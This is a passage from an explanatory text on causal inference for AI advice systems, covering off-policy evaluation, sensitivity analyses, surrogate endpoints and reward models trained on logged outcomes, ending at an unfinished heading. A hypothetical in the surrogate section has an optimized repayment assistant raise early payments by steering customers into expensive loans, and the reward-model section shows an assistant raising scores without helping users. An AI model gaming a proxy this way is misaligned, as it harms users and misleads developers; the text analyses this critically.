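Analysts can keep the weights manageable by describing each text with a few features, such as its length or tone. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reduced each reply from a health chatbot to its style (concise or detailed) and the tool it used, if any. Capping the weights at 50 affected no more than 0.29% of them. But Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate the propensities from the log, so the result again depends on the log recording every confounder.

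Their findings are also fragile. They rest on 280 ratings from seven students, and the ranking of policies seems to depend on how the reward weights different users. Always using a tool scored 0.304 on the combined reward, against 0.044 for never using one. But it scored lower on both parts of the reward when the paper reported them separately, without the user-specific weights.

Features also introduce a new kind of confounding, because they tend to occur together. Suppose a warm tone has no effect on repayment, but 80% of the assistant's warm answers mention a payment date and only 30% of its cool ones do. If mentioning a date raises the repayment rate by 4 percentage points, warm answers will do 2 points better than cool ones (0.5 × 4), even with random sampling. Making the assistant warmer without adding dates would not increase repayment.

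Analysts can adjust for the rest of the text, usually through an embedding (a list of numbers that summarizes it), but an embedding of the full text also captures the tone. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) prove in *The Confounder Trap* that if a classifier can identify the exposure from an embedding with error rate R, at most R/α of the texts can have propensities between α and 1 − α. With a 1% error rate, at most 10% of texts have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. An embedding this detailed leaves little overlap, but a cruder summary would leave out confounders.

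Neubrander and colleagues therefore hide the words that define the exposure before they train the embedding. For a study of sentiment in reviews, they would hide "loved" and "hated" but leave "book" and "movie". In their simulations, hiding these words improved overlap and reduced bias. The method works best when a known list of words defines the exposure, which is rarely true of tone.

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) instead remove information about the exposure from the finished embedding. They designed this method for experiments in which researchers rewrite texts to strengthen one feature, because rewriting tends to shift related features too. Neubrander and colleagues object that in ordinary logs, removing all information about the exposure also removes real confounders, because a confounder by definition helps to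 predict the exposure. In another approach, which *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) attributes to Imai and Nakamura, a language model produces or reproduces the texts, and researchers use the model's internal representation of them to adjust for other features.

In their work on stochastic algorithms, Athey and colleagues accept that features of a response occur together. They estimate the effect of warm answers, for example, as the system writes them, including whatever else tends to accompany warmth. To estimate how likely a warm answer was, a developer can save each context and later draw more responses from the same model. If three out of ten drafts are warm, the propensity of a warm answer in that context is about 0.3. The analyst can weight by this figure without knowing anything else about the user, which deals with both the unique contexts and the enormous weights.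 Contexts in which every draft has the same tone provide no comparison. If the service returns probabilities, the developer can instead log one unseen response and its probability relative to the one the user saw. Athey and colleagues call each such exchange a "micro experiment".

An estimate for a bundle holds only while the bundle stays the same. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "deployment gap" for the difference between a strategy's value in the log and its value when a different generator writes the responses. In the example above, an analysis of the log would favor warm answers, but a new model might write warm answers without dates. The paper's method closes the gap by drawing responses from the old system until one matches the chosen strategy. If 20% of the old system's answers are warm, this takes five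 draws on average.

On a benchmark of personalized movie descriptions, their method raised the average reward from 0.10 to 0.24. The reward came from a simulator trained on real users' responses. The proof that improvements carry over to deployment assumes the log contains no unmeasured confounding. The method also can't produce anything the old system would not have written.

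## Testing how far an observational estimate could be wrong

Adjustment removes only the confounding from factors recorded in the log, but an analyst can look for signs of what remains. The quickest checks are to run the same analysis where the true effect must be zero, then calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. It then helps to know how closely the method's past estimates matched the results of later experiments.

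### Looking for effects that cannot exist

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect is zero, so any apparent effect must come from bias or chance. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, require that the two things compared have no causal link and that the comparison suffer from the same bias as the comparison the analyst cares about.

Outcomes that precede the advice always meet the first condition. Suppose the repayment company knows who paid their phone bill on time in the month before the assistant launched. If 60% of organized customers and 40% of strained ones did, then 56% of the people who later followed the plan had paid on time, compared with 44% of those who didn't. Comparing the two groups would give the plan an estimated effect of 12 percentage points on payments made before anyone had seen it.

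This shows that there is confounding but not how large it is. The confounding in the main comparison is 24 points, so subtracting 12 from 29 would still leave an estimate of 17, more than three times the true effect. The analyst also has to leave the phone bill out of the adjustment, because adjusting for it would make the gap in phone payments disappear even if the log lacked other important confounders.

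Advice that the system generated but never displayed is another useful control. Suppose the company had first run the assistant without showing its output, and it drafted a suggestion to call a human adviser for 20% of organized customers and 60% of strained ones. Customers with a draft would succeed 40% of the time and the others 57%, so the unseen advice would appear to lower success by 17 points.

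That check detects confounding in whom the system advises, but not in who follows the advice, because nobody could follow a hidden draft. To detect confounding in who follows advice, the analyst needs something people choose to do that can't affect the outcome, such as taking the placebo pills in the Coronary Drug Project. The company might look at who accepts an offer to change the app's colours.

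Passing such a test does not prove that confounding is absent. Bots and colleagues point out that the data may be too sparse, two biases may cancel out, or the control may miss one of the confounders. A failed test is also ambiguous. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) note in *Negative controls* that measurement error or missing data can also produce a false association, and that bias in the control need not mean bias in the main comparison.

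Analysts should therefore say in advance which bias the control is meant to catch and what result would count as zero. But Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which 43.5% did not specify the bias and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

With dozens of negative controls, an analyst can estimate how far off a method usually is. Suppose 40 outcomes that the plan can't affect show gaps that average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5. An estimate of 18 points for a new outcome is 1.6 standard deviations above the average gap from bias alone, which is not significant by the usual standard. This calibration assumes that the 40 controls represent the biases in the main comparison, and it makes real effects easier to miss.

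### The E-value

Sensitivity analysis starts from the assumption that a hidden factor exists. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe such a factor with two ratios. For the repayment plan, f is how many times more common the factor is among followers than among non-followers, and s is how many times it multiplies the chance of success. The factor can inflate the observed risk ratio by at most

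B = (f × s) / (f + s − 1)

The E-value is the size that f and s would both need, if they were equal, to explain away the whole association. In the repayment log the risk ratio is RR = 67/38 = 1.76, so

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.76 + √(1.76 × 0.76) ≈ 2.9

In this invented example, we know the hidden factor. 80% of followers are organized, compared with 20% of non-followers, so f is 4. Without the plan, 70% of organized customers succeed, compared with 30% of strained ones, so s is 2.33. That gives B = 1.75, nearly enough to remove the whole association. The true risk ratio must be at least 1.76/1.75, or about 1.01. The actual ratio is 55/50 = 1.10, which is above this lower limit.

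For a confounder to explain the whole result, only one of the two ratios has to reach the E-value of 2.9. With f at 4, for example, an s of 2.36 would be enough. So the result isn't necessarily safe just because being organized multiplies success by only 2.33.

The E-value also depends on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. If the outcome is failure, the same data give a risk ratio of 62/33, and the E-value rises to 3.2. Analysts should also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. It is 2.8 for the log of 10,000 people. For a log of 40, the interval includes no effect, so no confounding is needed to explain the result.

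The phrase "without assumptions" in Ding and VanderWeele's title applies to statements about how strong a hidden factor would have to be. They acknowledge that setting a limit on its actual strength is an assumption. The calculation also leaves out other problems, such as accounts that disappear from the log.

Some readers may find percentage points easier to judge. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) describes the G-value, the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. It is 27 points here, so a bias of 24 points would leave the result statistically significant even though most of the estimate would be due to bias.

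### The marginal sensitivity model

An analyst can also set a limit on hidden confounding and calculate the range of effects that remain possible. In the marginal sensitivity model, e(x) is the propensity estimated from the log and e(x, u) is the true propensity once the hidden factor u is known. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, write the limit as

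1/Γ ≤ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ÷ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ≤ Γ

Taking the hidden factor into account can change a person's odds of following the plan by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

*Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) explains how Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on outcomes. In the repayment log, followers fail 33% of the time, so with Γ = 2, non-followers would have failed at most 66% of the time with the plan, and at least 34% would have succeeded. Non-followers fail 62% of the time, so followers would have failed at least 31% of the time without the plan, and at most 69% would have succeeded. Half the customers are in each group, so the success rate would be at least (67 + 34)/2 = 50.5% if everyone followed the plan and at most (38 + 69)/2 = 53.5% if nobody did. The lowest possible effect is therefore −3 points.

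| Γ | Possible effect of following the plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 points |
| 1.5 | 11 to 41 points |
| 2 | −3 to 47 points |
| 4 | −19 to 56 points |

The range first includes zero at a Γ of about 1.9. The range for a Γ of 1.5 excludes the true effect of 5 points because the hidden factor, being organized, is stronger than that limit allows. Being organized raises the odds of following the plan from 1 to 4, so the correct Γ is 4.

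An analyst who doesn't know what the hidden factor is can still compare it with factors in the log. Customers who paid by direct debit follow the plan 68% of the time, so their odds are 2.1, compared with 1 for customers overall. A Γ of about 2 means the hidden factor is as informative as direct debit. An analyst who knows the field may expect a larger value, but *A simple sensitivity analysis method for unmeasured confounders via linear programming* (2023) lists the difficulty of defining a plausible range as one of the model's weaknesses.

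A small group can also determine Γ. Suppose the analyst adjusts for direct debit. Strained customers who paid that way have true odds of 0.25, but the odds estimated from the log are 2.1, so the correct Γ rises to 8.5. A Γ of 1.9 would be enough for the organized customers, who make up four-fifths of the direct-debit group. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) proposes limiting the average strength of the confounding instead, which can give narrower ranges. Reporting the Γ at which the decision would change is usually more informative than defending one chosen value.

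### How adjusted estimates compare with experiments

A more direct test is to set aside an experiment's control group, estimate the effect from the remaining data, and compare the estimate with the experiment's result. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) did this with 15 advertising experiments at Facebook. Each experiment made a random group of users eligible for an ad, but only some of them saw it. The paper compared eligible users who saw the ad with those who didn't, using six methods based on matching, weighting and regression.

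They measured lift, the percentage by which an ad raised the rate of purchases or other actions among people who saw it. These four experiments measured purchases, and the adjusted figures come from comparing users with similar propensities:

| Experiment | True lift | Raw comparison | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 11 | 8.6% | 392% | 7.1% |
| Study 4 | 73% | 316% | 99% |
| Study 15 | 2.4% | 126% | −13% |
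| Study 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 1,724% |

Adjustment worked well in study 11 and fairly well in study 4. But in half of the 14 experiments that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently off by more than a factor of three. No method was reliably best. In study 4, combining matching with regression gave 74%, which was almost exactly right, while regression alone gave 37%. Without the experiment, an analyst would have had no good reason to prefer the combined method.

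The usual diagnostic, which checks whether the exposed and unexposed groups have similar recorded characteristics after matching, did not separate the good estimates from the bad ones. The groups looked similar in every study, including study 9. The researchers calculated that correcting study 9's estimate would require a hidden factor with 5 to 10 times the explanatory power of everything they had recorded.

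More data and newer methods still left large errors. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 Facebook experiments with more than 5,000 features. They used propensity score matching and double machine learning, a doubly robust method that uses machine learning to predict both exposure and outcome. The median lift was 28% for early steps such as viewing a page, with a median error of 115 percentage points; 19% for intermediate steps such as adding an item to a basket, with a median error of 107 points; and 6% for late steps such as buying the item, with a median error of 62 points.

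In a 2022 draft of *Close Enough?*, both adjustment methods still improved on the raw comparison in roughly four-fifths of cases or more, but double machine learning removed at least 80% of the bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the outcome. The estimates were more accurate for ads aimed at new customers than for ads aimed at people who had probably dealt with the company before. The draft attributes the errors more to the data than to the models, because Facebook chose who saw each ad through auctions whose details it did not keep.

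The bias in estimates about AI advice could be larger or smaller than these errors. Facebook targets people who are likely to buy, and ads have small effects, so the bias from selection can easily be larger than the effects themselves. With the repayment plan, customers choose for themselves.

Observational methods have sometimes matched experimental results. The same draft describes a 2021 study by Tunuguntla that did so using detailed records of each bid for an ad. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues mention a job-training experiment whose result observational methods had failed to reproduce in 1986. Imbens reproduced it in 2015 with improved methods, although the experimental result had been public for decades by then.

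The closest match on an AI product comes from Netflix. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much engagement would fall if Netflix removed particular rows of titles from its homepage, then compared the estimates with 11 experiments that removed them. The R² was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. But there were only 11 experiments, and a fitted line can have a high R² even if every estimate is double the measured effect. Netflix's recommender also deliberately varied what it showed and logged the probabilities it used. The result is good evidence for logging these probabilities, but it provides little evidence about how well adjustment works when people decide for themselves whether to follow advice. Few published studies compare adjusted estimates with experiments in that setting.

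### A standard for accepting or refusing an estimate

A sceptical reader can ask for five things:

| What to report | When to refuse the estimate |
|---|---|
| The estimand, and how people came to receive or follow the advice | It answers a different question from the one being decided |
| Raw and adjusted estimates, with the covariates used and the cases dropped | The analyst adjusted for something the advice could have changed |
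| A negative control chosen in advance, with its confidence interval | It shows an effect, or the interval is too wide to rule out a bias that matters |
| The strength of hidden factor that would change the decision | A factor no stronger than one already in the log would be enough |
| How the method has compared with an experiment on a similar product | There is no such comparison, and a wrong decision would be costly |

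The fourth row refers to the decision because an effect can be real but too small to matter. If the plan is worth its cost only when it adds at least 3 points, the analyst should calculate what would bring the estimate down to 3 rather than zero.

The raw repayment estimate fails two checks, neither of which requires knowing who is organized. The phone-bill check shows a 12-point effect where none is possible, and a Γ of 1.9 is enough to erase the result, while direct debit alone reaches 2.1. Adjusting for direct debit lowers the estimate to 22.6 points but leaves a 9-point gap in phone payments, so the adjusted estimate isn't reliable either, though the plan may still have an effect.

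The standard also helps in judging published claims. *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) reports that AI recommendations raised LinkedIn's main sales measure by about 60%. Its difference-in-differences estimate compares sales representatives in North America, who got the tool, with those elsewhere, who did not, over the six months before launch and the six months after. The estimate would also include any improvement specific to the North American market after launch. Before accepting the 60%, a reader could ask whether North American sales of products the tool never recommended also grew more than sales of those products elsewhere.

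## Using early measurements in place of slow outcomes

The repayment trial takes six months to measure success, but the company may want to decide within weeks whether to launch the assistant. It could look at something that happens sooner, such as whether a customer makes a payment in the first month. In the trial, 50% of customers who see the plan make a first-month payment, compared with 40% of those who see the ordinary payment page. In the company's older records, 80% of customers who made a first-month payment went on to succeed, compared with 30% of those who didn't.

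Statisticians call an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. Here the true gain is 2.5 percentage points, but using payment as the surrogate gives a prediction of 5. Payments rise by 10 percentage points and payers are 50 points more likely to succeed, so the predicted gain is 0.10 × 50 = 5 points.

### What a correlation leaves out

The 50-point gap compares people who pay early with people who don't, but the company needs to know how much success changes when the plan changes who pays. A measure can be good for predicting who will succeed but poor for predicting the effect of such a change. In the Kenyan trial, for example, AI Consult improved the rated quality of clinicians' notes without clearly reducing treatment failure.

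Cancer research has the same difficulty. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* looks at checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Their effects on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, correlated at only 0.42 with their effects on overall survival (95% interval 0.04 to 0.81). The early measure apparently missed some of the drugs' longer-term effects, so relying on a surrogate can lead researchers to overlook a real benefit as well as to infer one that doesn't exist.

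Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter standard than correlation. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should have no effect on the final outcome either, and the reverse. To make this checkable, he required that the final outcome be independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome,

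P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate must also help predict the outcome. In the repayment trial, Prentice's criterion would mean that customers who paid in the first month succeed equally often whether or not they saw the plan, and that the same is true of those who didn't pay.

The criterion fails if the treatment also affects the outcome in a way that bypasses the surrogate. Prentice's example is a cancer drug that shrinks tumours but has life-threatening side effects. Two patients whose tumours shrank equally then have different chances of survival, depending on which drug they took. So a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when doctors compare two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

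The criterion can also fail when the whole effect passes through the surrogate, if a hidden factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. This happens in the repayment example, as the figures below show.

### How a better surrogate can accompany a worse outcome

These failures can reverse the sign of an estimate. *Criteria for surrogate end points* introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

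Suppose the company tries a different plan, with a tiny first instalment and much larger ones later:

| | Paid in month one | Success among payers | Success among others | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment page | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Tiny first instalment | 60% | 60% | 30% | 48% |

More people pay in the first month, and in both rows payers succeed far more often than non-payers. Going by the old records, we would expect a success rate of 60%. But many customers can't manage the later instalments, and the success rate falls to 48%.

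The paradox can occur without a second path. Suppose that, out of 1,000 customers, another plan persuades 200 to pay early whose outcomes would have been the same anyway. It also deters 100 from paying early who would have been 50 percentage points more likely to succeed if they had. First-month payments rise by 100 and successes fall by 50, although an early payment never hurts anyone. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that cover these cases: whether the treatment could do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, whether confounding could explain the surrogate's association with better outcomes, and whether the treatment could change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate affects the outcome.

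*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes in each arm, the treatment must not make low values of the surrogate more common, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. The tiny-instalment plan breaks the last condition, since its payers succeed 60% of the time instead of 80%. Checking that condition requires data on the final outcome, which the company was trying to do without. An older study may have such data, but *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) notes that the treatment could still do harm in a new study that measures only the surrogate.

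### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

The best-known medical case involves patients who have frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack and are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would also prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and suppressed premature beats in 1,727 of them. The trial randomized only these patients, so everyone assigned to a drug had already improved on the surrogate. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died over an average of 10 months, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and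 26 among 743 on placebo.

More early measurements might not have helped, and doctors would have had little warning without a trial that counted deaths. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that fainting, heart failure, angina and other nonlethal events were about equally common in both groups. The drugs also increased deaths from cardiac causes other than arrhythmia, 17 against 5, and the researchers could not explain how the drugs caused either these deaths or the deaths from arrhythmia.

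*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the trial's result too far, to patients with heart conditions quite unlike those studied.

### Building a surrogate index

A single early measure can easily miss part of a treatment's effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures to predict the final outcome. The method has three steps.

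1. Take historical data that contain the early measures S, background traits X and the final outcome Y. They need not record who got the treatment. Fit a model of the outcome, μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X, historical data]. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Run a short experiment that records S and X, and use the model to predict the final outcome of each person in both arms.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control arm from the average in the treatment arm.

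If the model is linear, this is the same as multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's coefficient in the historical data and adding up the results.

For this difference to equal the long-term effect, assignment in the experiment must be unconfounded, which randomization ensures, and the early measures must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. The two data sets must also be comparable, meaning that people with the same early measures and traits have the same expected outcome in both. Finally, the historical data must include people with the early measures that occur in the experiment. These assumptions cannot be tested with the two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

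Athey and colleagues use online advertising to illustrate the value of several measures. In historical data on informative ads, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait ad gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based only on clicks would overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

### The job-training test

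Athey and colleagues tested the index on data from GAIN, a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California that researchers had evaluated with a randomized trial in the late 1980s. They treated Riverside, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls, as the short experiment and hid its later results. Their historical data covered 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they hid which of them had been in the programme.

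The outcome was the average employment rate over nine years (36 quarters), which the programme raised by 6.4 percentage points in Riverside. An index built from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the employment effect in those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded.

This is a good result, though the test was somewhat easy because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average, so part of the outcome was already known. The estimate also depends on how many quarters are used. One quarter of data gave an estimate of 1.1 points and two gave 3.3, and someone running a new programme would not know in advance that six were enough. From the fifth quarter on, however, the estimates stayed between 5.5 and 6.5.

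Restoring the hidden data made it possible to test the assumptions. Given six quarters of early measures, being in the programme no longer helped to predict employment, as Prentice's criterion requires. The comparability assumption failed, since people in Riverside had employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early measures and traits, a small but statistically clear difference. The index still came close to the actual long-term effect, and Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier trials.

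### Where the repayment forecast goes wrong

The repayment company's calculation is a surrogate index with one early measure. The index predicts a success rate of 55% for customers who see the plan (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30) and 50% for those who don't (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30). The second figure is right and the first is 2.5 points too high. Here is what happens to 1,000 customers who see the plan:

| | Customers | Successes the index predicts | Actual successes |
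|---|---|---|---|
| Would have paid in month one anyway | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Pay in month one because of the plan | 100 | 80 | 55 |
| Don't pay in month one | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **550** | **525** |

The index treats the 100 new payers like the people who have always paid early. But people who pay early without any help tend to have steady incomes and good habits, which also help them five months later. The new payers would have succeeded 30% of the time without the plan, and an early payment raises that to 55%. If it adds the same 25 points for everyone, the other 25 points of the historical 50-point gap are due to confounding.

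In this example, the plan affects outcomes only through first-month payments, yet Prentice's criterion fails because early payers succeed at different rates in the two arms. Among customers who see the plan, 375 of the 500 early payers succeed (75%), compared with 80% of early payers in the control arm. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how the same problem on digital platforms leads to overestimates of long-term effects.

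The forecast also looks more certain than the real result. With 5,000 customers in each arm, the 95% interval for the index runs from about 4 to 6 points, assuming the historical link is known exactly. The interval for the effect on actual six-month success runs from 0.5 to 4.5. The index is more precise because it leaves out everything that happens after the first month, and its interval does not contain the true effect.

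### Combining data when hidden factors last

Some methods try to remove this kind of confounding by using a short experiment and historical data to correct each other. In *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination*, Imbens, Kallus and colleagues (2022) assume that the historical data also record who got the treatment, although people chose it for reasons the data don't show. Those hidden factors may also affect the early and final outcomes.

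Their method divides the early outcomes into three groups in order of time, S₁, S₂ and S₃, such as payments in the first, second and third months. All of them contain clues about the hidden factor. The analyst looks for a score h, built from the second and third groups, that satisfies

E[Y | S₁, S₂, A, X] = E[h(S₂, S₃, A, X) | S₁, S₂, A, X]

in the historical data, where A is the treatment. Under the method's assumptions, a score that passes this test responds to the hidden factor in the same way as the final outcome does. The analyst then calculates the score for everyone in the experiment and compares the randomized arms.

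The assumptions are demanding. With the hidden factor and recorded traits held fixed, the first group of outcomes must affect the third group and the final outcome only through the second. The first and third groups must also be detailed enough to reflect all the ways the hidden factor varies, so a single yes-or-no payment record would not be enough for a factor with four levels. The early outcomes under each option must follow the same pattern in both data sets.

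Imbens and colleagues tested the method on the GAIN data by estimating the programme's effect on employment in the twentieth quarter. They used the San Diego data as the experiment. From Riverside, they selected people so that education influenced who appeared to have joined the programme, then deleted education from the data. With a standard technique for keeping the fitted scores stable, their three estimators had 56% to 95% less error than a simple comparison of participants with non-participants. An earlier method that does not allow for lasting confounding reduced the error by at most 40%. Without the stabilizing technique, one of the new estimators had an average error more than four times that of the simple comparison in one setting. The researchers tested only a single hidden factor, which they created themselves, and a real log may contain several.

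*What Should an Experiment Measure?* (2026) treats this as a design problem. The experiment and the historical data both record the treatment and one early measure, and the experiment also takes a detailed early measurement that the historical data lack. The paper gives conditions under which the two sources together determine the long-term effect.

### Learning the link from past experiments

Technology companies that run thousands of randomized experiments can also use past experiments to estimate how effects on an early measurement relate to effects on a slow outcome. Suppose the repayment company once tested reminders, which raised first-month payments by 8 points and six-month success by 2 points, and a simpler payment page, which raised them by 4 points and 1 point. In both tests, success rose by a quarter of a point for each extra point of early payments. Applying that ratio to the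 plan's 10-point increase in early payments gives 2.5 points, the correct effect on six-month success. The confounding in the old records doesn't affect the ratio, because both effects were measured in randomized groups. This method still assumes that the plan works in the same way as the reminders and the payment page did.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked an index against 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test arms in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*. The index used 14 days of data on a measure to predict its average over 63 days. Its conclusions about statistical significance matched the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Much of that agreement was easy to achieve, since about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, and a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have matched that often.

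The launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the changes with a significant benefit and none that turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed benefits, while two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. That is a good trade for a company that can easily try something else next month, but a hospital may care more about the size of each effect than about the number of tests it can run.

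Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run, and that it is often hard to find a better surrogate than an early measurement of the final outcome. They also named exceptions, often involving content quality. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer checks against clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

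The experts generally preferred to learn the link between early measurements and slow outcomes from experiments rather than from ordinary records. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, observational methods often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

Experiments can also produce a false link between early and late effects. Suppose a company runs 100 tests in which both arms get the same product. By chance, some arms will contain more enthusiastic users, who are more active in both the first week and the sixth month. An analyst who plots the sixth-month differences between arms against the first-week differences will find a strong relationship, although every true effect is zero. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and estimate the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same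 chance imbalance can't affect both.

Past experiments may be unrepresentative too. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually stop a test early when the results are very bad, so companies know less about how surrogates behave for harmful changes. Evidence about chatbots may also differ from evidence about feeds and recommendations, and debt or illness is less closely connected to first-week activity than next month's viewing is.

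### When the AI system starts to aim at the surrogate

A surrogate that has predicted the slow outcome in a hundred experiments can still stop predicting it once developers use the surrogate to train or select an AI system. If the surrogate is early payments, the system will change in whatever ways raise early payments, including ways that nobody had tried before.

Suppose the company keeps choosing the version of the assistant that produces the most first-month payments. The original plan led to 100 extra early payments and 25 extra successes per 1,000 customers. The newest version leads to 200 extra payments, but half of them come from customers who took out an expensive loan, at the assistant's suggestion, to pay the first instalment. Among those 100 customers, the loans cause 30 accounts to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The surrogate has improved twice as much as before, so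 the ratio from past experiments predicts that the success rate will rise by 5 points. Instead it falls by half a point, because the 30 failures outweigh the 25 extra successes that come with the other 100 payments.

Optimization can cause this when it produces a version unlike those in the past experiments. Choosing among similar versions would not necessarily cause it, because the ratio already reflects how they behave. An expert in the platform workshop gave the example of a company that finds a correlation between activity on day 7 and day 60, then sends users a notification every seven days. The notification raises activity on day 7 without creating whatever habit used to connect it to activity on day 60. The same concern applies when developers use user ratings as a reward.

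Adding a second measure, such as new borrowing, would reveal the loans. It would protect the company only until the system began raising payments in another way that neither measure detected, so someone has to keep checking the final outcome.

### Choosing, validating and retiring a surrogate

A company that needs early answers can proceed as follows.

1. Name the final outcome and draw the paths by which the AI output could affect it, including harmful ones. Ask VanderWeele's three questions about each candidate surrogate.
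2. Start with the early version of the final outcome, such as whether the account is up to date after one month. Add other measures only if they cover a path it misses, and prefer an index that staff can explain when it moves.
3. Learn the link from randomized experiments on similar changes. If there are too few, use historical records, adjust for what came before the early measure, and treat the result as provisional.
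4. Test the link on experiments that played no part in building it. Report errors in size as well as sign, and count how many harmful changes it would have launched. *PROXIMA* (2026) also looks for groups of users in which a surrogate fails, since a good average can conceal them.
5. Write down which kinds of change the surrogate is for and how large an effect on it past experiments have covered. A link learned from reminders that raised payments by 8 points says little about a new model that raises them by 30.
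6. For some launches, keep a random group of customers on the old version until the final outcome arrives. Sigerson and colleagues report that even a few long experiments are valuable for this.
7. When those results come in, compare people in the two arms who had the same early measures. In the repayment trial, early payers succeed 75% of the time with the plan and 80% without it, which shows that the historical link overstates the plan's benefit.

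The company should stop using the surrogate, or re-estimate its link to the long-run outcome, if the long-run results fall outside a margin it set beforehand. It should do the same when it starts training the assistant on the surrogate, because the new version may have advised thousands of people before six-month results show a problem.

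## How a reward model learns the kind of user instead of the quality of the response

Companies also use logged outcomes to train AI systems, usually through a reward model, which reads an AI output and predicts how good the outcome will be. The company then trains its assistant to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the scores reflect who received an output instead of how it affected them, the assistant will learn to raise its scores without necessarily helping users more.

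### Fitting the scores

Each training example contains a context x, an output y and an outcome Y, which here is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The reward model gives the output a score r(x, y) between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −(1/n) Σ [Yᵢ log r(xᵢ, yᵢ) + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − r(xᵢ, yᵢ))]

The loss is lowest when r(x, y) = E[Y | x, y], the success rate among logged cases with context x and output y. The score therefore predicts success under current practice, but training an assistant requires E[Y(y) | x], the success rate if we intervened to give output y in every case with context x.

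The loss does not distinguish between features that cause success and features that merely accompany it. If a phrase appears mostly in replies to people who would have succeeded anyway, the reward model will learn to rely on it because doing so improves its predictions. As with the asthma pattern, neither a longer log nor a test on held-out data would correct this.

The company then trains the assistant to maximize

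average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new assistant, old assistant)

KL measures how far the new assistant's output probabilities have moved from the old one's, and β sets the penalty for moving. A high β keeps the new assistant close to the old one, which limits the damage from a wrong score but also limits good changes.

### Long replies in the repayment example

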